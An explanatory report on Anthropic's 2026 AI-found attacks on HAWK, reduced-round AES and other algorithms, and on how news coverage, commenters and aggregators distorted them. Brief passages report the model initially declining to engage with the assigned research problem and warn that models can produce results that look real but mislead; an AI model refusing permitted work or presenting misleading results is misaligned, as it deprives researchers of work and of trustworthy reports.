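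Without HAWK, there is still Falcon, a lattice scheme with small signatures for which NIST is preparing a standard. Signatures in its smaller version are about 666 bytes. Its public keys are shorter than HAWK's, so a key and a signature together take 1,563 bytes for Falcon and 1,579 for HAWK-512. HAWK's main advantage was simpler signing, since Falcon needs arithmetic that is hard to implement safely. That would have mattered most for small devices, such as the hardware wallets in which some people keep their keys.

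Bitcoin's existing plans don't depend on HAWK either. According to CoinDesk, BIP-360, a proposal to give Bitcoin quantum-resistant addresses, specifies three algorithms that NIST has already standardised. It includes several so that users have a fallback if somebody breaks one. HAWK's failure supports that precaution. Its withdrawal came years before any blockchain could have adopted it as a finished standard.

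CoinDesk connected the July results to a companion proposal, BIP-361, which would freeze more than a third of all bitcoin. Supporters of BIP-361 argue that time is short because attacks are improving by up to 20 times. The connection is weak because a better attack on HAWK doesn't bring anyone closer to breaking an elliptic curve. At most, the HAWK attack shows that a model can speed up this kind of research, which is a reason to start early but doesn't help in choosing a date.

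On social media, a user called waxwing expected more results like the HAWK attack against post-quantum schemes in general, but very few against schemes built only from hash functions. Researchers had been finding holes in the other schemes for years without AI. Hash-based schemes avoid the mathematical structure that attackers exploit, but waxwing complained that for the same reason "we can't do anything nice with them". Their signatures are also large. The smallest in NIST's hash-based standard take up 7,856 bytes, about 14 times as much as HAWK-512's. HAWK's efficiency and its weakness both came from the same structure, a highly regular lattice. One person's forecast is not strong evidence, but blockchain developers will have to weigh the efficiency of structured schemes against the risk of attack.

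### The Poseidon result

Near the end of the July post, Anthropic mentions "fairly limited improvements" to attacks on three other algorithms, each by less than a factor of ten. One of the three is Poseidon, a hash function designed for zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. For example, a user can show that a payment is valid while keeping the amount private. According to CoinDesk, many systems that use these proofs rely on Poseidon, including privacy protocols and rollups, which process payments in batches and record the outcome on a main blockchain.

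Real systems use Poseidon, but not HAWK or seven-round AES. Someone who broke Poseidon completely might be able to forge proofs and steal money.

A gain of less than ten times saves an attacker at most 3.3 bits, which would make no practical difference to an attack that needed around 2^128 steps. Anthropic doesn't specify in the post whether its attack covers the full function or only a weakened version. It published no paper or code for this result in July, and described the wider set of experiments as preliminary.

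People did not need to move funds in July because of the Poseidon result, but developers had reason to watch for the details that Anthropic hoped to publish, and perhaps to pay for more review. Poseidon has had far fewer years of scrutiny than SHA-256, and Anthropic wrote that it hoped to improve on the attack.

Another of the three algorithms, SHA-1, is easy to confuse with SHA-256, a different function that Bitcoin uses. Cryptographers broke SHA-1 in practice years ago, and an improved attack on it doesn't carry over to SHA-256.

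### Why people connected Mythos with banks

Readers had been hearing about Mythos and banks since April. On April 7, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of large banks to an urgent meeting at the Treasury. They wanted to make sure banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models and were taking precautions, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). The security publication OODA Loop lists the heads of Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo among those present. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan could not attend.

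The first accounts relied on unnamed sources, but White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett soon confirmed the meeting on television, as Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) reports.

The meeting was about software. *Treasury Secretary and Federal Reserve Chair Warn Bank CEOs About Cybersecurity Risks* (2026), a memo to clients from the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, described the danger as the model's ability to find and exploit "critical software vulnerabilities". An attacker who finds one may be able to break into a bank that runs the vulnerable software, however strong the bank's encryption is.

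Flaws in an algorithm are in principle more serious than flaws in software, but the ones Mythos found in July were in a weakened cipher and an unused signature scheme. The April warning gave banks much more to do because Mythos had found flaws in software that people were using.

The alarm continued into the summer. On 26 June, *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries* (Mueller, 2026) reported that advanced models had increased banks' fears of an outage that would stop them sending money. Ten days earlier, TechRadar had published Askarov's (2026) opinion piece *Finance survived the quantum threat by preparing early*, whose headline continues "Mythos won't make it so easy". The headline mentioned Mythos alongside a threat to cryptography six weeks before Anthropic announced any attack on an algorithm.

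A week before the July announcement, CNBC reported that the Federal Reserve itself had gone at least three months without access to the model. ChinaTechNews' *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026), which reprints the report, adds that Anthropic had given a select group of banks and other institutions access, and that some had used the time to start fixing their software.

In the opening paragraphs of its post, Anthropic distinguishes between the two kinds of flaw, and also explains that without secure cryptography, online banking "would be open to cybercriminals". That is true and a fair explanation for a general reader, but someone who remembered the April meeting could easily have taken it to mean that banks were now in danger.

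### Official statements and market prices

General web searches found no statement about the July results from a bank, a financial regulator or a cryptocurrency exchange, and no reliable report that the news moved the price of bitcoin or any other asset in July or August. The searches did not cover companies' own announcements or daily market reports, so they could have missed a short notice or a small price movement. The lack of statements is roughly what one would expect, since a bank has little reason to comment on an attack on a cipher it doesn't use.

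The financial reaction came in December, in response to different news. Roberts (2026), in *Coinbase CEO declares Code Red*, reports that Bitcoin fell by nearly 15 per cent after that month's warnings. Abrams (2026), in *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak*, reports that the foundation urged users of the privacy service Tornado Cash to withdraw their funds but described ordinary Ethereum wallets as safe.

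## Who made too little of the results?

Some headlines made too much of the July results, but some readers dismissed them entirely. Online comments can't measure public opinion, but they show how people arrive at a mistake. Most of the examples here are comments on Slashdot's excerpt from a New York Times article, which called the cipher "watered-down" without saying how. The rest are reactions to the same article elsewhere.

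### What the dismissive readers wrote

One reader overlooked HAWK when they objected that the model had cracked nothing, since anybody can write a cipher that can be broken within minutes. Anthropic's program recovered working keys for the challenge version of HAWK, and the designers withdrew the whole scheme a day later. The reader was right about AES in the everyday sense of "cracked", because nobody has read or will read a message with the July attack, even one encrypted with only seven rounds.

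Others suspected that Anthropic had made up an easy target. A commenter on Slashdot claimed to have outrun Usain Bolt "by redefining the metre and the second". Another wrote that it is easy to "weaken ciphers in ways that do not make much sense" and then announce novel attacks that no competent cryptographer would have bothered to look for. That does happen, but seven-round AES is AES with three rounds removed, and cryptographers had been attacking it since 2000. A third commenter pointed out that the designers of AES arrived at ten rounds by breaking shorter versions and then adding rounds as a safety margin.

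The target was also set before the model found anything. Anthropic's *Mythos Preview’s Chain of Thought in Discovering the AES Möbius Bridge* (2026), the record of the session that produced the central idea, describes a table of the best published attacks that the model could consult. According to a note in the table, any seven-round attack faster than 2^99 would be notable. The suspicion would be fairer about the weakened schemes in CryptanalysisBench, some of which had accidental flaws.

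A more technical commenter thought the AES result was "just code optimization" that made each check 200 to 1,000 times faster. The figures in Nasr and Carlini's paper show that most of the gain came from needing 256 times fewer checks, because the new method avoids guessing one byte of the key. In the simpler version, each check takes about a third more work than in 2013, so the overall gain is about 200 times. With every programming improvement included, each check takes less than a third of the 2013 work, and the overall gain rises to about 800 times.

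The commenter was partly right, though. Without any of the optimisations, the new idea would have made the attack slightly slower, taking 2^99.7 steps instead of 2^99. The attack also still needs 2^105 chosen plaintexts, as the commenter noted.

Another reader wondered whether "weakened" meant AES-ECB. ECB, or electronic codebook, is a way of using a cipher on a long message. It encrypts each 16-byte block separately, so identical blocks produce identical output and an eavesdropper can see the repetition. Someone replied that ECB has been bad practice for over a decade, which is true but has nothing to do with the July result. A program runs all ten rounds of AES whether it uses ECB or a better mode.

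The guess was understandable, because the excerpt didn't mention rounds. It was also loosely connected to the July attack, which assumes that the attacker can choose the exact blocks that go into the cipher. ECB would allow this, but the more common modes generally prevent it.

Some commenters did look up the details. One posted the abstract of the AES paper. Another concluded that seven-round AES was "now 8 bits more broken than it already was", and that this was interesting but didn't reduce the safety margin. The second comment summarized the result better than many news reports did.

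### How cryptographers ranked the two results

On his blog Cryptography Engineering, Matthew Green called the HAWK result "very meaningful" because the scheme had a real chance of becoming a standard. He called the AES result "much, much less interesting" and "very much a small increment in our knowledge", though he wrote that it sounds more exciting because most people panic when they hear of an attack on AES.

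Green still thought the AES work was real progress of a kind that excites scientists. He doubted how much of the speed-up would hold outside the paper, though the researchers' timings support a gain of about a hundredfold. He told people who still think of language models as "glorified autocomplete" to "stop thinking that", and gave the same advice to anyone who believes the models are already superintelligent.

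Frank Denis, who wrote *An improved attack on 7-round AES*, came to a similar view of the AES result. He told readers not to panic and called it "a clever incremental result". Denis based his walkthrough partly on a Japanese explanation by Satoru Kanno, which he praised, but the verdict is his own. Bruce Schneier gave the shortest verdict. After briefly describing the benchmark and the two attacks, he wrote that these were early results but "definitely something to watch".

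*AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026), an article on the security site postquantum.com, was the most critical of the press. It calls the coverage "predictably bad in both directions". It says some reports claimed that AI had broken post-quantum encryption, while others said that it had found "only implementation flaws", but it doesn't name any of them. The claim about implementation flaws is wrong because both weaknesses are in the mathematics. The article recommends treating the AES result as interesting research, the HAWK result as important evidence for a decision about standards, and neither as an emergency.

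The same writer had earlier underestimated AI's prospects in a June 2025 article on the site, which argued that AI attacks "implementations and the people using them, never the math". The writer now accepts that this was wrong. The article was mainly about training a neural network on messages and their encrypted versions in the hope that it learns to undo the cipher. In July, the model instead read published papers, worked on the mathematics and ran experiments, much as a human researcher would. Saarinen calls the older approach "ML cryptanalysis" and the newer one "AI cryptanalysis". Someone who knew only about the older approach's disappointing record could reasonably have doubted the July announcement, but that record did not apply to the way the model worked.

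Jon Callas gave the clearest dissent. He accepted that the AES attack was new and real, but wrote that it was "not a big deal" and wouldn't be "a publishable result if a human had done it". He compared it to an old joke in which a passer-by is amazed to see a dog playing checkers, and the owner shrugs because the dog always loses.

Callas is right about the practical importance, but probably wrong about publication. Cryptographers regularly publish attacks on seven-round AES that nobody could carry out. The one Sun and colleagues presented in August needs even more messages than Anthropic's. Callas also gave no verdict on HAWK, where the model did succeed, and he expected AI systems to improve.

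Cong Ling went to the other extreme. He had told NIST's mailing list that AI had beaten humans at cryptanalysis, and in the same message, which Saarinen reproduces, he imagined a worst case in which AI breaks every cryptosystem people have designed. The July results offer little support for that, especially for ciphers like AES. Green points out that designers deliberately make such ciphers messy and hard to untangle, and he doubts that more hours of machine reasoning alone will change much.

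### Why checking is the hard part

Green worried mainly about checking results. He wrote that models are good at producing real results but "much better at producing results that look real but are misleading". This is a bigger problem for the AES attack, which nobody can run in full, than for the HAWK-256 attack.

Computer-checked proofs help, but a person still has to check that the computer proved the right statement. In the AES paper, for example, the attack depends on wrong guesses almost never looking like right ones. Nasr and Carlini produced a computer-checked proof that such false matches are extremely rare, but it covers a longer identifier than the one the attack stores, and it assumes that wrong guesses produce random values. "We cannot directly prove the property that we actually need", they write. They rely on experiments for the rest, including one that tried all 4.3 billion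 possible values of four key bytes and found that only the correct one matched.

Papers written by people have a similar problem. Saarinen says the full versions of some 2026 conference papers run to 80 pages, including 50 pages of proofs that reviewers don't have to read. He expects conferences to start requiring computer-checked proofs when a proof is a paper's main contribution. On NIST's mailing list, the cryptographer Daniel Apon, who had independently confirmed the HAWK attack within hours, called for a shared standard for judging claims made with AI. According to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption*, his model was the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's list of ten signs that a claimed mathematical breakthrough is wrong.

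### The attacks that most reports left out

Anyone who dismissed the announcement because of the AES result also overlooked the attack Anthropic reported against 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for small devices that is part of an international standard. The best earlier attack on 13 rounds needed 2^98 pairs of messages and 2^86 steps of work. A billion machines, each encrypting a billion messages a second, would take about 20,000 years to encrypt that many pairs. The new attack needs fewer than 2^30 messages, or about a billion, which one of those machines could encrypt in about a second.

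The improvement on HAWK is far larger than the one on AES, and it is easier to check because the attack runs from start to finish. Anthropic's researchers can choose a random key and see whether the program recovers it. The post says this takes "under an hour" on a desktop computer in one sentence and "just a few hours" two sentences later, though either would be practical.

The model also found what Anthropic calls a practical attack on six of the 32 rounds of Serpent, a finalist in the contest that produced AES. Earlier published attacks needed more than 2^70 pairs of messages and 2^90 decryptions, but Anthropic gives no figures for the new attack.

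| Algorithm | What it is | Part attacked | Stated result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEA | Cipher for small devices | 13 of 24 rounds | Fewer than 2^30 messages, under an hour on a desktop |
| Serpent-128 | Cipher | 6 of 32 rounds | Practical key recovery, no figures given |
| Salsa20 | Cipher | Not stated | Gain of less than ten times |
| SHA-1 | Hash function | Not stated | Gain of less than ten times |

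The gains on Salsa20 and SHA-1 were as limited as the one on Poseidon, the hash function that some blockchain systems use.

None of this endangers data that LEA or Serpent protects at full strength. For LEA, Anthropic still had to work out exactly how many messages the attack needs, why some keys are harder to recover, and how far the method extends to 14 rounds.

Anthropic planned to publish the full LEA results after more investigation, and hoped to release details of its other findings "in the near future". A few web searches in early December found no paper on any of these attacks, although they could have missed one. Until Anthropic publishes the details, outsiders have only a few paragraphs to judge the attacks by, which is less evidence than they have for either of the two main results.

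A few reports mentioned the extra attacks. Paganini gave the LEA figures in full, and Constantin listed all five algorithms. Both wrote "13-round LEA" without adding that the full cipher has 24 rounds, so a general reader couldn't tell that the attack was on a weakened version. Constantin also named Serpent-128 without saying how many rounds were attacked, which makes a result on less than a fifth of the cipher sound like an attack on all of it.

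The writer at postquantum.com thought these results deserved more attention, and used LEA to argue that the real danger lies with ciphers few people have studied, such as private designs inside industrial equipment. LEA isn't quite an example of that, because it is published and standardised. But the contrast with AES does fit the argument. AES has been studied more heavily, and a week of searching improved the balanced version of the attack on it by only 2.7 bits.

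### How much the model did on its own

Readers also disputed Anthropic's claim that the model found the AES attack almost entirely by itself. One Slashdot commenter called the work "researchers commanding mythos with prompts". Others mocked the spelling in those prompts, and one asked whether the people who wrote them knew what they were doing.

Green read the same prompts as evidence of the model's ability. He wrote that the team had "strapped its nose to the grindstone until it found some" results, rather than carefully guiding it with expert knowledge. His reading fits the published messages better, since they contain encouragement and complaints but no cryptography. But the commenters were right that the model would have given up or changed its target if nobody had intervened.

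The published code shows that an attack works but not who thought of it, so it can't settle this argument. The best evidence is Anthropic's own record of the AES session, which the model rewrote for clarity. The model kept every action but summarised the programs and their output, and people wrote only the abstract.

The model had much more to work with than a few badly spelled messages. Its instructions for the session were to act as an "inventor" and find an entirely new kind of attack on six-round AES. It was not to use any of five familiar families of methods as its main approach, but the instructions included nine suggested directions and an explanation of how to test an idea. The model had 24 hours, 30 processor cores and several research papers. It could also read the notes of earlier AI agents, which had tried roughly 200 variations on known attacks without beating the best published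 ones.

The opening of the record leaves unclear how much of this guidance came from a person. Anthropic says that the model rewrote the system running the agents after the researcher complained that it wasn't trying, so the model may have drafted many of these instructions itself. The instructions also didn't contain the answer. They concerned six rounds, but the finished attack is on seven and improves a method from one of the five families they had ruled out. One of the nine suggestions, to look at groups of transformations, comes fairly close to the eventual idea.

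The claim of autonomy is weaker for HAWK. Anthropic says only that the model worked "semi-autonomously", and its post quotes none of the prompts from that project, so readers can't judge the human advice as they can with AES.

Saarinen complained that OpenAI and Anthropic make it sound as if AI can do research from a single prompt. In his experience, nobody can reliably get advanced work that way, and his test of the June attack on HAWK took far more prompting. His description of Anthropic's claims is a little unfair, because the company's account describes several prompts and a week of work. His experience doesn't contradict that account either, since he was steering other models step by step towards a particular goal, while Anthropic let a more advanced model search for days.

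Denis concluded that the researchers were responsible for the AES work and that the model was "a tool they used". They are responsible, since they decided to publish and vouched for the result, but "tool" understates what the model did. Nasr and Carlini credit it with the central idea, the optimisations and the arguments for why the attack works. They also had a language model run the numerical tests they designed to check the result.

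## Why did accurate material produce inaccurate accounts?

Anthropic published the limits of both results on the first day, and the post and the papers were free to read. Reporters, readers and software introduced most of the errors afterwards, as they shortened the material, put it into everyday words and copied from one another. Some of these steps are easy to document because both the original and altered versions are online. It is harder to establish what readers took from a headline, and the evidence comes from a few comments and from research on other subjects.

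### Words with two meanings

Cryptographers use "attack" and "break" even for methods that nobody could carry out. The word "flaw" is similarly misleading, because most people take it to mean a fault that somebody has to repair. The "flaw" that the July attack exploits in AES is the mathematical structure of the table that the cipher uses to swap bytes. The designers chose this structure deliberately, partly because it gives provable protection against another kind of attack, as Nasr and Carlini explain in a footnote.

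"Broken" is a fair word for HAWK, but Matthew Green wrote in Cryptography Engineering that even this attack does not break the real scheme "in the sci-fi sense". He also remarked that an attack on AES makes most people panic, which is probably right, though it is a professor's impression rather than a measurement.

One misreading can be traced step by step. Nasr and Carlini specify seven rounds in the title of their paper. Anthropic wrote of a "weaker version" of AES in the introduction to its post and gave the number of rounds later. The New York Times called it "watered-down". UpperBroccoli, a user of the discussion site Lemmy, quoted the passage, complained that the article was "frustratingly devoid of detail", and asked whether "watered-down" meant AES-ECB, which runs the full cipher. The guess comes directly after the quotation, so the cause is clear for this reader, but one comment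 doesn't show how many others made the same guess.

The Times also said that researchers test weakened ciphers to learn whether more powerful computers could someday crack the real ones. A Slashdot commenter called this "a very weird way of doing things" and objected that cracking a weaker version doesn't mean a stronger computer can beat a stronger version. The objection is sound against the newspaper's explanation, but not against the research. Another commenter explained the tests better, saying that a weakened version can reveal a faulty assumption behind the full design.

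The description of the model's behaviour changed too. Anthropic wrote that Claude at first "would not engage with the problem" because it considered an improvement impossible. The Times described the model as "first refusing to contemplate the problem" and wrote that, after some coaxing, "the chatbot sat with the puzzle" for a week. Antipov wrote in the SecurityLab headline that the model had refused to work to the script and broken an encryption system by accident. Antipov links to both earlier accounts, so the refusal almost certainly came from them, but SecurityLab seems to have added the accident.

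### The announcement's own wording

Anthropic's post contains sentences that sound alarming. After recalling the software flaws that Mythos had found earlier, Anthropic writes that Claude can now find mathematical flaws "in the algorithms themselves". In the next paragraph, Anthropic explains how signatures and ciphers protect websites, email and online banking, then warns that flaws in these widely used systems "could put billions of users’ data at risk". Anthropic then writes about 200 words on HAWK and AES before setting out the limits in full, in a paragraph that begins "To be clear".

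A critic could fairly object to that order. The two results come straight after a warning about widely used systems, so a reader may well assume that HAWK and seven-round AES are among those systems. The title mentions no limits. The summary does, but it says the advances "do not currently affect" production systems, and "currently" could suggest that the same two attacks might affect them later. Anthropic also sells access to its models, and an impressive result helps to advertise them.

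In Anthropic's defence, that sentence in the summary comes before any of the alarming ones. The warning about billions of users is true and explains why cryptography matters. Anthropic also calls both attacks "expected results" in the conclusion, which suggests it wasn't trying to cause a panic. CyberScoop worked from the same post and correctly reported that the attack doesn't work against the full cipher, and Live Science also got the question of safety right.

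The defence is convincing for people who read the post, but less so for those who saw only a short version, because some short versions kept the vivid phrases and omitted the conditions attached to them.

| Anthropic's wording | Later wording | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| "mathematical flaws in the algorithms themselves" | "mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms" (Constantin, headline) | The headline doesn't mention that one of the two is a weakened version |
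| "escaped discovery despite years of human expert review" | "years of expert review missed" (Constantin, headline) | Little, since Anthropic's phrase already blurred the difference between HAWK and AES |
| "could put billions of users’ data at risk" | "could affect billions of users if similar flaws are found" (ThreatCluster) | A general warning became an implication of these findings |
| "the standards that secure the internet" | "algorithms that secure the internet" (The Decoder, headline) | A phrase about standards in general now describes the algorithms attacked |

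The first three matches are close enough that borrowing is very likely. The fourth is weaker evidence, because "secure the internet" is a common phrase. Anthropic therefore supplied some of the language that later sounded alarming, as well as the inaccuracy about expert review. A title containing "reduced-round AES" would have made the limits harder to leave out.

### Figures and facts that changed on the way

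Anthropic gave the AES attack's speed-up as 200 to 800 times, but the Times reported 200 to 1,000 times and attributed that range to the company. The newspaper's upper figure also exceeds Nasr and Carlini's highest estimate for the whole attack, which is about 840 times.

Rounding is the most likely explanation. The paper's abstract gives the old attack as 2^99 steps and the new one as 2^89.3 at best, which Green, for example, shortened to 2^89. 2^99 is 1,024 times 2^89, which a reporter could reasonably round to 1,000. The lower end also fits, since 2^99 is 194 times 2^91.4.

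The figure could also have come from an interview or an earlier draft. Antipov, who links to the Times, reports Nicholas Carlini's remark that a year earlier, models had failed at problems he had solved as a teenager. The remark isn't in Anthropic's post, so the Times had probably spoken to Carlini.

The higher figure then spread, though this didn't affect anyone's safety. Slashdot repeated it in its introduction to the excerpt. Antipov used it although his article also links to Anthropic's post, which gives the correct range. One Slashdot commenter then disputed the claim that the attack was "more than 1000 times faster", wording that makes the top of the range the minimum.

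Copying can do worse damage to powers of two. When another Slashdot commenter pasted in the abstract of the AES paper, the exponents lost their superscript formatting, and 2^105 chosen plaintexts became "2105". An attack that needed only about two thousand messages would be a disaster for a cipher. The person who replied understood the abstract anyway, but a reader new to the subject might not have. CyberScoop probably made a mistake converting the same number into words when it reported 400 octillion messages, which is a hundred times too low.

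SC Media's summary of The Hacker News is the best-documented example of wording changing from one report to the next, because SC Media names and links to its source. Anthropic had described the symmetry behind the HAWK attack as "previously unexploited". The Hacker News changed this to "previously unused", and SC Media changed it to "previously unknown". The last version is debatable, since researchers had known what such a symmetry would allow but not how to find one.

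In shortening The Hacker News's report, SC Media also made an error that understated the attack. The Hacker News had reported that Anthropic's published code works only on HAWK-256, and had given the reduced security estimates for the larger versions. SC Media wrote that the attack "specifically targets" HAWK-256 and left out the estimates. A reader would conclude that the versions meant for real use were unaffected, when the attack had weakened them so badly that HAWK's designers gave up the scheme.

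In his post, Bruce Schneier confused the benchmark with the two attacks by combining neighbouring facts. The abstract he quotes there lists the five models tested, and Mythos Preview isn't one of them. The Hacker News distinguished the benchmark from the attacks the next day.

The mistake is easy to understand because Anthropic presented the benchmark and the attacks in the same post, the two models have nearly the same name, and the benchmark includes seven-round AES. Schneier has written about cryptography for decades, but he published a few sentences on the evening of the announcement, so haste is a more plausible cause than lack of expertise.

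### Summaries written by software

ThreatCluster, which collects security news and summarises it automatically, used the phrase "critical vulnerabilities". Anthropic did not give either the AES or the HAWK result a severity rating. The closest phrase in its post is "a critical finding", which appears in a passage about reviewers who discover flaws late in a standards contest.

The page's design adds to the effect. ThreatCluster tracks intrusions and leaks, and its timeline has an entry headed "Claude Mythos Preview exploits vulnerabilities", as though the model had attacked someone. In a box for people "following this threat", the site invites them to track Anthropic. The entry for 29 July lists NIST as continuing to evaluate HAWK, although HAWK's designers withdrew it that day.

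The OECD's AI incident monitor had trouble categorizing the July results. Its software assigns each news event a label and prints the reasoning. In one of the two entries on the results, it chose "hazard". It rejected "incident" because no harm had occurred, and "beneficial use" because the model was not countering an external harm but looking for weaknesses "that could cause harm". By this logic, researchers who look for a weakness so that nobody deploys a faulty scheme are creating a hazard, which is close to the opposite of what happened with HAWK.

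The label is defensible under the monitor's definition. But someone who finds cryptographic research in a database of AI incidents and hazards could easily assume that something had gone wrong.

The other entry, in which the OECD software calls AES and HAWK "widely used encryption standards", may be based on a translation, because it once gives the model's name as "Mitos", the word for "myths" in Spanish and several other languages. The entry also mentions government export controls, which had no part in the July research, and covers cyberattacks on Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The source was probably a broad article about AI and security, and the software seems to have treated everything in it as one event.

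The errors on these pages are clear, but this account of their causes is partly guesswork, because neither page shows how the software produced its wording. Software also did not cause every error, since people wrote the SecurityLab headline and the Times's figure of 1,000.

### Research on press releases and headlines

Researchers have measured how exaggeration gets into science news, mostly in reports about health. None of the studies below examined the July announcement, and a company's post about cryptography may not affect news coverage the way a university's press release about medicine does.

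The best-known study is *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, BMJ, 2014). The researchers compared 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011 with the original papers and with 668 news stories. Three kinds of exaggeration each appeared in between 33 and 40 per cent of the releases.

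| Kind of exaggeration | News stories that exaggerated when the release did | News stories that exaggerated when the release did not |
|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 58% | 17% |
| Presenting a correlation as a cause | 81% | 18% |
| Applying animal research to people | 86% | 10% |

So the exaggeration in these stories was usually already in the press release, though journalists added some of their own. Both patterns seem to appear in the July coverage. Anthropic's post included the claim about years of expert review, but not SecurityLab's claim that the break was accidental. The study was observational, so it can't prove that the releases caused the exaggeration in the news. Press officers and journalists might each be tempted to exaggerate an exciting finding.

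Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019) tested the link in *Claims of causality in health news*, a randomised trial of 312 press releases from nine press offices. For some releases, the researchers suggested wording that matched the strength of the evidence, an explicit caution about cause and effect, or both. News headlines matched the evidence in 56 per cent of cases when the researchers had assigned the release to matched wording, and in 52 per cent otherwise.

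That is a small difference, but press offices did not always follow the suggestions. When the researchers compared releases by their published wording, the figures were 60 and 32 per cent. This comparison was not randomised, so press offices that accept cautious wording may differ in other ways. Journalists picked up the releases equally often whichever wording the researchers had assigned. If the same is true of technology news, Anthropic could have put the limits in its title without losing coverage, and some of the vaguer headlines might have improved.

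Headlines also affect people who go on to read the article. Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2014), in *The effects of subtle misinformation in news headlines*, gave volunteers articles under different headlines. One article reported that burglaries had risen slightly in the past year but fallen substantially over a decade. Some readers saw a headline about the rise, and others saw one about the decline. With factual articles like this, a misleading headline made readers worse at remembering the details it left out. The headline about the rise was accurate but incomplete, as were many of the July headlines.

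Many people share articles without opening them. In *Sharing without clicking on news in social media*, Sundar, Snyder and colleagues (2024) analysed more than 35 million Facebook posts containing links and found that about three quarters of the shares came from people who had not opened the link first. Much of that material was political, so the proportion could be quite different for a story about ciphers. But a second paragraph that accurately stated the attacks' limits would not have reached people who shared the story in July without opening it.

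### The "military-grade" encryption story of 2024

A similar story had circulated less than two years earlier. On 11 October 2024 the South China Morning Post reported that Chinese scientists had used a quantum computer to hack "military grade" encryption. The team, led by Wang Chao of Shanghai University, had used a machine made by D-Wave. Other outlets soon repeated the claim, and some wrote that the researchers had broken RSA, one of the most widely used public-key methods.

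The result behind the RSA claim was much smaller. *Quantum Annealing Public Key Cryptographic Attack Algorithm Based on D-Wave Advantage* described factoring a 22-bit number, which means finding the two primes that multiply to give it. RSA is secure only if nobody can factor the numbers in its keys, which normally have 2,048 bits. A 22-bit number is smaller than 4.2 million, and a laptop can factor it almost instantly by trying about two thousand possible divisors. Researchers using ordinary computers had factored an 829-bit number in 2020.

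"Military-grade" is a marketing term, usually for AES with a 256-bit key. The South China Morning Post made the connection to AES through three small ciphers, Present, Gift-64 and Rectangle, which have the same general kind of structure. Nobody had recovered an AES key, or an RSA key of a size used in practice.

The claim spread largely because outlets relied on the newspaper's account. The Quantum Insider repeated the phrase "military-grade encryption" in a headline, and three days after the first report CSO Online published *Chinese researchers break RSA encryption with a quantum computer*. The paper on RSA was in Chinese, so most reporters outside China could not easily have checked more than its English abstract. The abstract gave the figure of 22 bits, but that means little to someone who doesn't know how long a real key is.

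In both years, some writers treated a result on a small or weakened version of a method as if it applied to the version people use. In 2024, the report that the others copied contained that mistake. In July 2026, reporters had a readable English source that stated the limits near the top, and most of the outlets in the sample included them. This suggests that a clear source helps, though two episodes are too few to be sure. The results also differed, since an ordinary laptop could already do what the quantum computer did in 2024, whereas nobody had recovered a HAWK-256 key before Mythos found a way.

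## Did the same alarm return in November and December 2026?

Yes, in late November people again feared that AI had broken the encryption behind bank accounts and Bitcoin, and this time the fear spread before anyone had published a result. The papers Anthropic released on 30 November did not endanger any cryptography in use. But two days later, US officials disclosed that AI companies had privately reported weaknesses in cryptography that people rely on, so the alarm was partly justified.

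### How the rumours spread

On 27 November, Aaronson (2026) described what he had heard in *Every call*, an imagined telephone conversation with a financial newsletter. He wrote that he had "specific information" that AI labs would soon publish a major theoretical advance in cryptanalysis, but that it would not put any system in use in imminent danger. He had also heard "endless rumors" of other results that would be dangerous if they were real. He had no specific information about those results, but he took the rumours seriously, partly because earlier ones about mathematical breakthroughs had proved correct.

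Many readers treated the two as the same. Aaronson's previous post had made that easier by predicting that some of the labs' algorithms "will break currently deployed cryptosystems". The AI commentator Zvi (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, thinks much of the early talk came from people misinterpreting that post. Company staff contributed too. The Information's *Why Anthropic’s Cryptography Findings Spooked Encryption Experts* mentions vague social media posts by employees, and researchers who claimed to have seen the findings.

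By Saturday 28 November the Guardian had reported the rumours, in a story with "global chaos" in its web address. The newspaper noted that no company had confirmed them, according to *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* (Otto, 2026). The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase wrote the same day that it knew of no specific sign of an immediate practical threat. It singled out the rumour that someone had found a fast way to factor large numbers, which could let attackers recover RSA keys.

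On Sunday, Steve Weis, the Anthropic engineer who co-wrote the HAWK paper, posted a link to the website of the new Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) without explanation. Free Press Journal's *Has AI Cracked Banking & Bitcoin Encryption?* reports that some social media users and cryptocurrency traders took the post as a warning about banks and Bitcoin. The group reviews advances in cryptanalysis and advises on how to disclose them, whom to tell and how to prepare. Its 21 members come from universities, research institutions and industry, and serve in a personal capacity. They include Dan Boneh of Stanford, Yael Tauman Kalai of MIT and Matthew Green of Johns Hopkins. The website listed one statement as "Forthcoming" and didn't explain how the group would choose its cases.

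Weis replied that he was "just posting the link" and that the group was independent of Anthropic. He also asked people not to treat his post as "any sort of announcement". But users were right to expect an announcement. The statement appeared the next day and was about results that Anthropic had shared with several of the group's members on 16 November. However, those users were wrong about what the results would endanger.

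The Free Press Journal gives another reason why the link drew attention. In September Weis had announced that he had factored RSA-896, a public challenge number 896 bits long, with Claude's help. Anyone who had heard the factoring rumour could easily have taken that announcement as confirmation. Claude had adapted an existing factoring program, CADO-NFS, to run on graphics chips and coordinated thousands of idle ones. Weis said the factoring involved no new mathematics or algorithm, and that the work needed rises so steeply with length that the result doesn't carry over to the 2,048-bit keys in use. By the standard formula for this kind of program, a 2,048-bit number would take tens of billions of times as much work.

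### The papers of 30 November

Anthropic had briefed many cryptographers in advance, and the news leaked. One of them, Charles Hoskinson, posted a hash (a short fingerprint) of a paper's title so that he could later prove he had known it. Michael DeBono then used two AI models to guess plausible titles until one matched the hash. Aaronson (2026) published the title in *Now It Can Be Told* a few hours before Anthropic's release. He wrote that he didn't understand why the company hadn't released the paper once the rumours began, since it posed no imminent threat. That criticism seems fair, because for several days the public heard the alarm without knowing the limits of the attacks.

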